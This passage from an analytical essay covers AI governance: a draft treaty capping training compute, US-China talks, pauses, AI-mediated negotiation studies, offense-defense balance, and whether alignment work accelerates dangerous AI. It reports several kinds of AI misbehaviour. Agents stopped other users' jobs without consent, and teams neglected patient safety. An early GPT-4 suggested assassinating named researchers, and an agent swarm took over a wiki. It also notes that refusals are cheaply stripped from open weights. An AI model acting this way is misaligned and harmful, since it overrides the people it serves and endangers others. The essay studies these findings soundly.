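| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ of further training for a model that already exists | Forbidden |

These limits are strict enough that they would make it illegal to repeat the training run for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they considered dangerous in 2025, to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

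Scher and colleagues propose that anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored building. Governments would have 120 days to find all such chips, and would then update their lists at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Owners would keep their property and could keep running old models, but they would have to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors couldn't determine. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold for training compute and two years to reach the upper one.

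If algorithms improve threefold each year, in three years those 16 chips could do in 27 days a training run that would take them two years today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work. They compare these restrictions to the American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it.

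The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. The vetoes are realistic, since neither country would sign without them, but they make the council poorly suited to judging its own members. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep spying on each other and to act on their own if necessary. Countries that stayed out couldn't buy chips from members, so being the last holdout would become a disadvantage, as it did under the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, if these failed, action to disrupt its project.

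Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a member could leave the agreement and build a dangerous system before others could react. A site the size of Horinger could in theory reach the 10²⁴ limit in about three and a half hours and complete a run a thousand times larger in just under five months. Destroying the world's AI chips would give everyone years of warning, but people would lose the safe uses of AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring.

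The research ban is the most troubling part for anyone who values free inquiry, and probably the hardest to enforce, because people can think about algorithms without the secret laboratory they would need to make plutonium. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend the risk of authoritarian abuse by comparing it with the alternative, in which perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This comparison is fair only if somebody is likely to build a superintelligence that obeys them, which Scher and colleagues mostly doubt.

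Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but it is already dated. The draft mostly leaves people free to run existing models, because those of August 2025 didn't seem able to do much to advance AI research by themselves. Leading companies now give AI a growing share of that research. Scher and colleagues warned that governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

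### What exists at the end of 2026

No measure in force comes close to this. The main American one is an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Each company is to set up a team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

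Auditors could be useful because they might discover that a model deceives its testers, and a board would find it awkward to ignore them. But the accord has no penalties, doesn't limit what the companies may build, and doesn't apply to anyone who hasn't signed. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, which would fix only the lack of penalties.

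The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much closer to pre-emption. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The act would also make seeking a worldwide ban American policy.

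The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some people would say that companies already sell such systems, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on how the agency interpreted the definition. MIRI's thresholds are cruder but easier to apply, since a developer can count operations before training begins.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Republicans have since lost the midterm elections, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and it would then need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Even if it passed, it would apply only to people subject to American law. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

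The two governments have at least begun to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. Bessent expected them to compare methods for testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side committed to slowing down. Two days before the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

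In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This might prevent an accidental war, but it doesn't restrict the AI that either country builds. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation at the same meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together. Xi can call for restraint more easily while China is behind in AI, so his words are weak evidence that China would accept inspectors.

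In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a recurring dialogue on AI. Both are limited to non-military uses, and neither has power over anyone. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in September 2026 technology executives urged the UN to act.

### What a pause would buy

Governments that can't achieve full pre-emption might still manage a pause. Even a temporary pause can be valuable, because it gives researchers time to work on the control problem and governments time to build institutions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each year of a pause brings a 5% chance of solving the control problem and an independent 2% chance of achieving adequate coordination. A five-year pause then has about a 30% chance of producing at least one of them, and a ten-year pause about 51%. Adequate coordination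 would be worth more than a solution to the control problem, because it would also protect humanity from the later hurdle.

How long a pause could last depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues think that even a joint American and Chinese pause would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide.

Some people think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that a system weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, while one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. This is a good reason not to count on the plan, but it doesn't rule out that fairly capable systems could do much of the research while people check it. If they could, a pause would be most valuable once AI had reached that level. But starting later means more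 chips to track and more capable models already in circulation.

A pause can also end badly if companies stockpile chips and keep improving their algorithms in private, because they could then make several years of progress almost at once. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after five years the same chips could do 243 times as much, before counting any new chips. Developers would then race through the most dangerous stage with less time to notice problems than if they had never paused. MIRI's draft reduces this risk by restricting research and letting the council cap chip production, but a simple ban on large training runs would not.

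For this reason, a pause needs an exit plan from the start. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and broadly agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the more powerful systems. Governments could raise the computation limit gradually and test the new models at each step.

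Each of these conditions requires judgement from people who will be under pressure. A government that believes it is ahead will be tempted to declare the problem solved, while one that is behind may never agree. Scher and colleagues also expect that leaders may one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

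## Whether AI helps coordination and defence as much as destruction

A leader who suspected a rival of running a secret AI project could ask an AI system to look for evidence of it. Christiano was counting on help of this kind when he argued that AI might help people coordinate as much as it helps them create destructive technologies. Dai's reply was that equal help would not make q, the chance that humanity coordinates after AI but before the later hurdle, as high as one half. If coordination and the later hurdle each have a constant chance of arriving in any given year, then

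new odds = old odds × (speedup of coordination ÷ speedup of destruction).

If AI speeds up coordination and destruction equally, the odds don't change. The crude estimate of q from past arms control was 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. Starting from that estimate, AI would have to speed up coordination five times as much as destruction to raise q to one half. If it sped up destruction five times as much as coordination, q would fall to about 0.04.

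### How AI could make agreements easier

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when fighting destroys things that both sides want. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each can then expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than 40. Fearon thought that governments miss such bargains mainly because they hide or exaggerate their strength and can't commit to keeping their promises. Both problems also hinder arms control, and AI could reduce both.

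Monitoring is the clearest case of AI helping coordination. If people had to watch everyone on Earth for 16 waking hours a day, in eight-hour shifts, the world would need twice as many watchers as it has people. AI makes this possible, though expensive, and a system far less capable than a person could do most of the watching. Using AI to read satellite images and shipping records is easier and less intrusive. But governments can also use AI to forge records and hide what they are doing, so monitoring may not improve even if the tools do.

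Inspections often fail because a government has legitimate secrets to protect. The United States gave this as a reason for rejecting visits to biological laboratories in 2001. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) showed that physics can sometimes solve this problem by letting an inspector check whether a warhead is real without learning its design. The warhead's owner secretly loads a set of detectors with the exact complement of the pattern that neutrons make when they pass through a real warhead. The inspector decides at random which detectors to use on the object being checked and which to use on a warhead known to be genuine. If the two objects match, every detector ends up with the same total and the inspector sees a blank picture, whereas a mismatch produces a pattern.

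AI might do something similar for secrets that are harder to measure than neutrons. Two governments could jointly build an AI inspector, let it read all of a laboratory's files, have it answer one agreed question, and then erase it. This would work only if each government were sure that the inspector was honest and that the other hadn't tampered with it. Convincing an enemy of this would require a better solution to the control problem than convincing a customer would.

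AI could also make promises more reliable. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who hand their decisions to computer programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. One program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and cheats otherwise. If both players choose this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching. Governments would find this much harder, because they would have to prove that the program controls their missiles or data centres. Nobody can yet read a large AI system's weights and reliably predict what it will do. Reliable commitment would also make threats more credible, which could help an aggressor.

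Forecasting is less likely to be decisive. *How AI Is Changing War and Peace* (Williams, 2026) lists crisis forecasting, negotiation planning and ceasefire monitoring among the ways AI can support peacebuilding. If rival governments got the same estimate of who would win a war, they would have one less reason to fight it. But they would probably train their systems on different secret information, so their estimates could still differ. Warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and other states had 14 years' warning of North Korea's first nuclear test but did not prevent it.

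### What the mediation experiments found

The best evidence that AI helps people agree comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

In a typical session, five people each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system used these rankings to simulate an election. Participants then ranked the best drafts themselves and criticized the winner, and the system revised it.

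To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Participants also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after a correction for their greater length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI mediates better than an experienced diplomat.

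Talking through the machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, and it grew by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change among another 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, so the mediation itself seems to have mattered. But who mediates may not matter much, because opinions converged by a similar amount in the rounds where the human mediator won. The machine's main advantage may be that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

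In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The Brexit result is a bad sign for arms control, where the parties are usually more entrenched than British voters and have much more to lose. Arms control can also require parties to give up weapons or factories, while participants in the experiments gave up neither after endorsing a statement.

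Later work has given mixed results:

- Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand how it works and think it is more objective than it is, according to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*.
- Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, compared AI with novice human mediators in simulated disputes. The AI was significantly better at reducing negative emotion and suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that it helped people reach better deals was only marginally significant.
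- *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI facilitators in groups of three that allocated money to charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without one.
- *Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments with 5,000 participants. In one of them, an AI that prompted people to spell out their supporting arguments moderated extreme positions on a form of gun regulation.

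*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by some of the original researchers, reports that the simulated election contributed more to the machine's success than the quality of its drafting did. That is encouraging, because people can inspect the voting rule and change it, for example to give minorities more weight. It also means that whoever chooses the rule has a lot of power, and two hostile governments would have to agree on the rule before the mediator could start.

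### When AI agents do the negotiating

Even with AI, mediation takes up a lot of participants' time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. They could each send an AI agent instead, but three studies from late 2026 suggest that agents that work well alone can still do badly as a group.

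*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for all the users with a team in which each agent acted for one user. It used 77 scenarios in which users' requests competed for something scarce. In one environment, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams achieved 30% when their agents could send each other messages, and 7% when they couldn't.

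Larger teams were also more passive. In teams running Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% with four agents to 10% with sixteen. Agents running the GPT and Qwen models instead acted too freely, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

The single agent resembles a singleton, and the team resembles independent states. Clear rules closed much of the performance gap between agent and team, which weakens the support these results seem to give world government. At a simulated clinic, each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment in a full calendar. The Opus 5 team succeeded for 70.5% of patients, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. After Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent a short set of booking rules, the team's success rate rose to 95.3%. In another environment,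 where agents placed group orders, many teams failed because an agent checked out before reading its messages. When a software check made agents read their messages first, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73% of the runs they had previously failed, compared with 45.5% when the runs were repeated without the check.

Those remedies needed someone with the authority to write rules for everyone, as an experimenter has over AI agents. Nobody has that authority over the United States and China. The experiments therefore suggest that AI could make an existing agreement work much better, but they are weaker evidence that it would help anyone reach one.

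Agents can also neglect safety when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The given data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. A team of one manager and eight programmers chose safety less often than a single agent running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's.

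The cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group assumes that a problem is somebody else's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it was missing patients and to try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements reliably helped, but group chats and mutual reviews didn't.

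More capable models won't necessarily fix this. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest, at 3 points, on a news recommendation task. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the results less well on the news task, and all the models came from Anthropic, so the size of the effect on other tasks and in other developers' models is uncertain.

Copies of the same model may also coordinate poorly because they make similar decisions. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents tried to complete eight jobs with shared resources. Groups running the model Sol completed six on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent's instructions contained a different number, but only 5.12 when all nine contained the same number. The different numbers hardly changed how often agents requested one particular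 resource overall, so they probably helped by giving otherwise identical agents a way to divide themselves up.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that "turning up the volume" on each person's agency doesn't automatically make society better able to survive. If every government gets an excellent, obedient AI negotiator, the governments will still want different things. This is a serious objection to the view that solving the control problem would raise q by itself.

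### A century of invention in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimated that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast, so once it rivals the human total, research as a whole should accelerate sharply.

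To show what this would be like, they imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Nuclear close calls happen more than once a year. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed that the government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

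MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that AI won't accelerate everything equally, because people and institutions are hard to speed up. If it did, thought and debate would keep pace with technology, and the same events would happen sooner. For a government, a tenfold acceleration of technology is like keeping the old pace of invention while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

A faster designer would have saved almost no time on Moderna's Covid vaccine, for example. Moderna designed it within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize it until December. Even after Pfizer published its trial results, the regulators' advisers took almost a month to meet about its vaccine, possibly because the agency had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

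A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that without AI, adequate coordination and the later hurdle would each take 100 years on average to arrive, so q is one half. AI then makes some of the work behind each of them ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

| Work that AI speeds up tenfold | Average wait for coordination | Average wait for the later hurdle | q |
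|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 100 years | 0.50 |
| 30% of coordination, all of invention | 73 years | 10 years | 0.12 |
| 90% of coordination, all of invention | 19 years | 10 years | 0.34 |
| 30% of coordination, half of invention | 73 years | 55 years | 0.43 |

Even if AI can speed up almost all the work of diplomacy, the remaining work will limit how fast coordination can happen, and invention has slow parts too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to speed up fields such as mathematics and computational biology most, because researchers there can make progress by reasoning or simulation, and to speed up fields that need slow or expensive experiments less. A weapon that someone can design on a computer and make with ordinary equipment would therefore arrive early, while a drug to treat its victims might have to wait for clinical trials.

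Rapid progress can also undermine agreements that would otherwise hold. In Fearon's example, a country that expects its rival to become much stronger has a reason to fight now, because the rival will later be able to demand a better deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse worried that this kind of war could break out if China began to clearly overtake the United States. They also expected rapid progress to reduce the expertise and resources needed to make biological weapons. In the earlier illustration, ten times as many capable people meant ten times as many attempts.

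Governments could use AI to keep up with technological change. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* argues for building tools that help people think and coordinate, before decisions that once took years have to be made in months. This is sensible, but the tools have to reach officials who are willing to use them. If dangerous technology arrived within three years of AI good enough to transform government, few institutions would have changed much.

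### Getting safe through defence

Differential technological development, Bostrom's policy of getting protection first, could make up for poor coordination, because governments don't have to stop anyone from using a weapon that no longer works. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested stockpiling better protective equipment, building systems to detect new pathogens, and fitting indoor spaces with far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills germs in the air. The equipment and lamps would work against many germs, including some that nobody has yet thought of, and they wouldn't need a treaty to work.

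Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed this into a political programme in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, short mainly for "defensive acceleration". It covers defence against physical attacks, disease, hacking and misinformation. Buterin argued that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, tend to be freer because their people don't need a powerful ruler to protect them. If he is right, d/acc avoids the risk of tyranny that comes with the singleton-lite and the Panopticon.

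Buterin himself wasn't certain defence would be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he proposed that governments be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Such a cut would need much of the coordination that d/acc is supposed to make unnecessary.

It is also hard to predict which side a technology will favour. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that this can depend on how much both sides invest. When both invest little, further investment may help the attacker, while at higher levels it helps the defender. For example, an invader can break through gaps in the front line until the defending army has enough soldiers to cover the whole front.

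Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and that attackers and defenders search equally hard and independently. Defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side has a probability p of finding any particular flaw, the attackers can expect to have 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws to exploit:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attackers know about |
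|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Computers become less safe if AI takes both attackers and defenders from 10% to 50%, but much safer if it takes both from 50% to 99%. So AI could be bad for security for several years and good for it afterwards, though civilization has to survive those years to benefit.

In early 2026, AI seemed to give software defenders an advantage over attackers, but it lasted about a month. In March, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious, but had turned the flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In April, Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working attacks.

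Anthropic then practised a form of differential technological development. It held Mythos Preview back from general release and first gave it to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. But when Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The table assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. In practice, people have to write the patch, test it and persuade millions of users to install it, which is another example of the speed mismatch.

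Attackers may also suffer less from the weaknesses of AI teams, because a team that neglects safety can still be good at breaking into computers. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that teams of agents exploit previously unknown flaws substantially more often than single agents do. Defence also depends on people admitting what went wrong. Paliskara and colleagues mention an incident in the spring of 2026, made public only in September, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki.

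Biology is less favourable to the defender in the long run. A program has a finite number of flaws, which its owners can in principle fix, but nobody can list every possible pathogen or patch the human body. Defenders need general protections, such as clean air, in a great many buildings. The evidence on whether AI helps biological attackers was more reassuring, though it is already old. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks using either AI or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

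The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6. These results suggest that practical skill was still an obstacle in the summer of 2025. They are weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026, or about people who already have laboratory training.

Restricting dangerous research can also slow defenders, as the American Society for Microbiology warned about the new US limits. Drones may be an even harder case for defenders. MacAskill and Moorhouse judged that building a swarm currently costs much less than protecting against one, and calculated that a large aircraft hangar could hold one beetle-sized drone for every person on Earth.

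### What would have to be measured

History gives almost no direct information about q. Humanity has not achieved adequate coordination in the 81 years since 1945. If the yearly chance of achieving it had been above about 3.6%, the chance of going this long without it would have been less than one in twenty. No technology has ended civilization in that time either, so the same calculation gives the same upper limit for the yearly chance of a fatal hurdle. Both chances could be far below that limit, so their ratio, which determines q, could be almost anything. The limit for the fatal hurdle is also less reliable, because it can only be calculated in a world where civilization has survived.

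Researchers could learn more by measuring how AI changes the ratio:

- How long does each stage of an international agreement take, from the first proposal to working inspections, and which stages does AI shorten?
- How many more people can complete a difficult laboratory task with each new generation of AI? Trials like the one with novices would have to use harmless substitutes and include people with some training.
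- After AI finds a serious software flaw, how many days pass before attackers can use it, and how many before most users have installed the fix?
- Do AI mediators help hostile parties who have something to lose, compared with professional mediators, and do the parties keep their agreements a year later?
- Can agents from different developers, acting for rivals, cooperate when nobody has the authority to appoint a leader?

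If AI cut the average time to reach an agreement from ten years to five, and the average time between new mass-casualty technologies from 30 years to six, coordination would be twice as fast but these technologies would arrive five times as often. The odds of coordinating in time would fall to 40% of their previous value, so a q of 0.5 would fall to about 0.29.

Most of these measurements concern ordinary negotiations and users, while q depends on the last government to hold out and the most dangerous person with access to a laboratory. Researchers cannot test whether a nuclear-armed government would obey an inspector who found it breaking the rules. They could at least record what governments do when AI monitoring exposes smaller violations, such as illegal fishing or smuggled chips, and whether better evidence makes governments more willing to act against an ally.

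## Whether alignment work brings dangerous technologies closer

The delay argument assumes that solving the AI control problem is at worst a waste of effort. Nielsen thought that trying to solve it could do real harm. In his April 2025 essay on superintelligence, and in a postscript he added that June to test his own case, he argued that much of the work on alignment (today's word for what Christiano called control) speeds up dangerous technology without making the world better at surviving it. His argument has four premises:

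1. AI is dangerous because of the power it confers, whoever or whatever holds that power.
2. People can cheaply turn an aligned system, or the methods for making one, into an unrestricted system.
3. Alignment makes AI easier to sell, which attracts money and brings more powerful AI sooner.
4. Companies pay for alignment because it helps their products, while protection against the technologies AI will help people invent goes short of money.

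The first premise depends on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which nobody can test in advance. The other three are empirical, and as of late 2026 there is some evidence on each.

Nielsen thought alignment was almost never the best choice for people deciding what to work on next, though he wasn't recommending that anyone build unaligned superintelligence. He compared alignment to arm strength in a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms are probably necessary, but a swimmer who trains nothing else will eventually get slower.

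### Making unrestricted AI from aligned AI

Nielsen argued that "understand the world as deeply as possible" is a clear goal for an engineer, while guardrails depend on a shifting social consensus about which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armies will set different limits from companies that sell chatbots, and some open-source groups will set none. He concluded that unrestricted AI will always be easier to build than aligned AI.

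Training an AI to refuse harmful requests makes it less useful to a terrorist, but alignment also includes making an AI do what it is told, which a terrorist needs too. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) reports that OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to refuse harmful requests. A tester with access to the early version pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. The early version was more dangerous than the finished product because it served its user more faithfully.

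Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. Guest and colleagues cited an experiment that largely did this for hundreds of dollars on consumer-grade computers, about what Esvelt's group spent on its pathogen test. If the weights stay on a company's servers, outsiders have to get around the refusals or steal the weights, and the company can fix a weakness or withdraw the model. The second premise is well supported for downloadable models, but for the most capable systems it depends on how well companies guard them.

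In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examined the conflict between reducing misalignment and preventing misuse. Someone who wants to seize power with an AI needs it to follow a plan through many steps, which a badly aligned system won't reliably do. They concluded that several popular alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely to the extent that they work. The developers of one such technique, in which one AI system supplies the feedback for training another, had already warned that it would make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

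Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung denied that alignment has to increase misuse. Research on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when it receives strange or hostile inputs, should make models harder to trick without making them easier to redirect toward new goals. A very capable AI that aimed to avoid misuse might also be good at avoiding it. However, customers want an assistant that obeys them, and many safety researchers want one whose goals people can correct, which would also let people replace those goals with worse ones.

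Many defenders of alignment accept that misuse is a serious danger but reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse. They argue that people need very specific conditions to flourish, and most goals a machine might have would not preserve them. A dictator usually wants living subjects, and may die or face rivals with their own AI. This reply is convincing about dictators but not about a group like Aum Shinrikyo. It also fits Christiano's model, in which uncontrolled AI rules out a good outcome, while a world full of obedient AI still has a chance q of building adequate institutions before the later hurdle. Nielsen would answer that q is small in such a world. He expected several parties to build superintelligence and come into conflict, unless one of them achieved totalitarian dominance. He thought the governance needed to manage this was "almost entirely absent today".

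### Human feedback and the success of ChatGPT

Nielsen's main example of alignment work speeding up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped develop. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI used the method on ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive, but ChatGPT was polite enough for the general public. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Investors and rival companies then invested heavily in AI.

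In 2023, Christiano defended his work on training models with human feedback. He thought that the method had little effect on AI companies' income at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed the method once it became profitable. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

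He also doubted that keeping AI unhelpful was a good way to slow it down. He thought that if chatbots stayed clumsy, people would underestimate the technology for longer, and investment would rise more suddenly once they realized what it could do. He compared the idea to opposing a simpler tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn voters against taxation. He expected most of the useful safety research to happen once researchers could study nearly dangerous systems, so he valued time gained earlier less than time gained later.

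One reader disagreed about the size of the effect. He credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and thought human feedback accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano accepted that $10 billion was plausible out of $200–500 billion, if "AI investment" covered everything the large technology companies spent on AI. But he estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI development by one to four weeks, while the reader estimated eight to sixteen.

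Some evidence came in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile behaviour. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback of this kind. Christiano's critic took this as a sign that the cheaper substitutes don't produce a product a company can sell. Another reader replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without such training did not. The case is suggestive, but it involves only one product, and Microsoft hadn't described its training.

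A few weeks may sound trivial, so it helps to compare them with what alignment research might achieve. Take Christiano's optimistic case, where P1 is 0.1 and q is 0.5, and add an even chance that somebody solves the control problem in time. Humanity's chance of getting past both AI and the later hurdle is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.325.

A research programme that raises the chance of a solution from 50% to 51% adds 0.0045. If each year of acceleration lowers both P1 and the chance of a solution by two percentage points, then bringing dangerous AI forward by a year subtracts about 0.024. The programme therefore does more harm than good if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than about ten weeks. On Christiano's estimate of a few days, the work was easily worth doing. On his critic's estimate for ChatGPT, it could have been a mistake, unless it raised the chance of a solution by more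 than one percentage point.

The inputs are invented, but in the same calculation, lowering q from 0.50 to 0.49 would also cancel the programme's benefit, so timing may not be the main issue. If popular, well-behaved AI spreads powerful tools before institutions are ready for them, that could easily do more harm than dangerous technologies arriving a few weeks sooner.

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, generalized the worry about human feedback. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to release a system until the safety problems that are obvious to them have been solved, but they would release it with obscure problems unsolved. Solving an obvious problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Dai concluded that making an obscure problem obvious is almost as good as solving it, because it gives the people in charge a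 reason to wait.

He anticipated Christiano's answer that researchers may have to solve the obvious problems first to learn how to solve the obscure ones. Dai's rule also assumes that an obvious problem delays a release. One reader expected competing companies to go ahead even if they could see a 20% chance of catastrophe. If so, solving the problem would make the system safer without bringing the release forward. Companies do sometimes wait, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Nobody has counted how often this happens. A record of delayed releases and the reasons for them would test the third premise better than arguments about ChatGPT.

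### Chalk for a doomed climber

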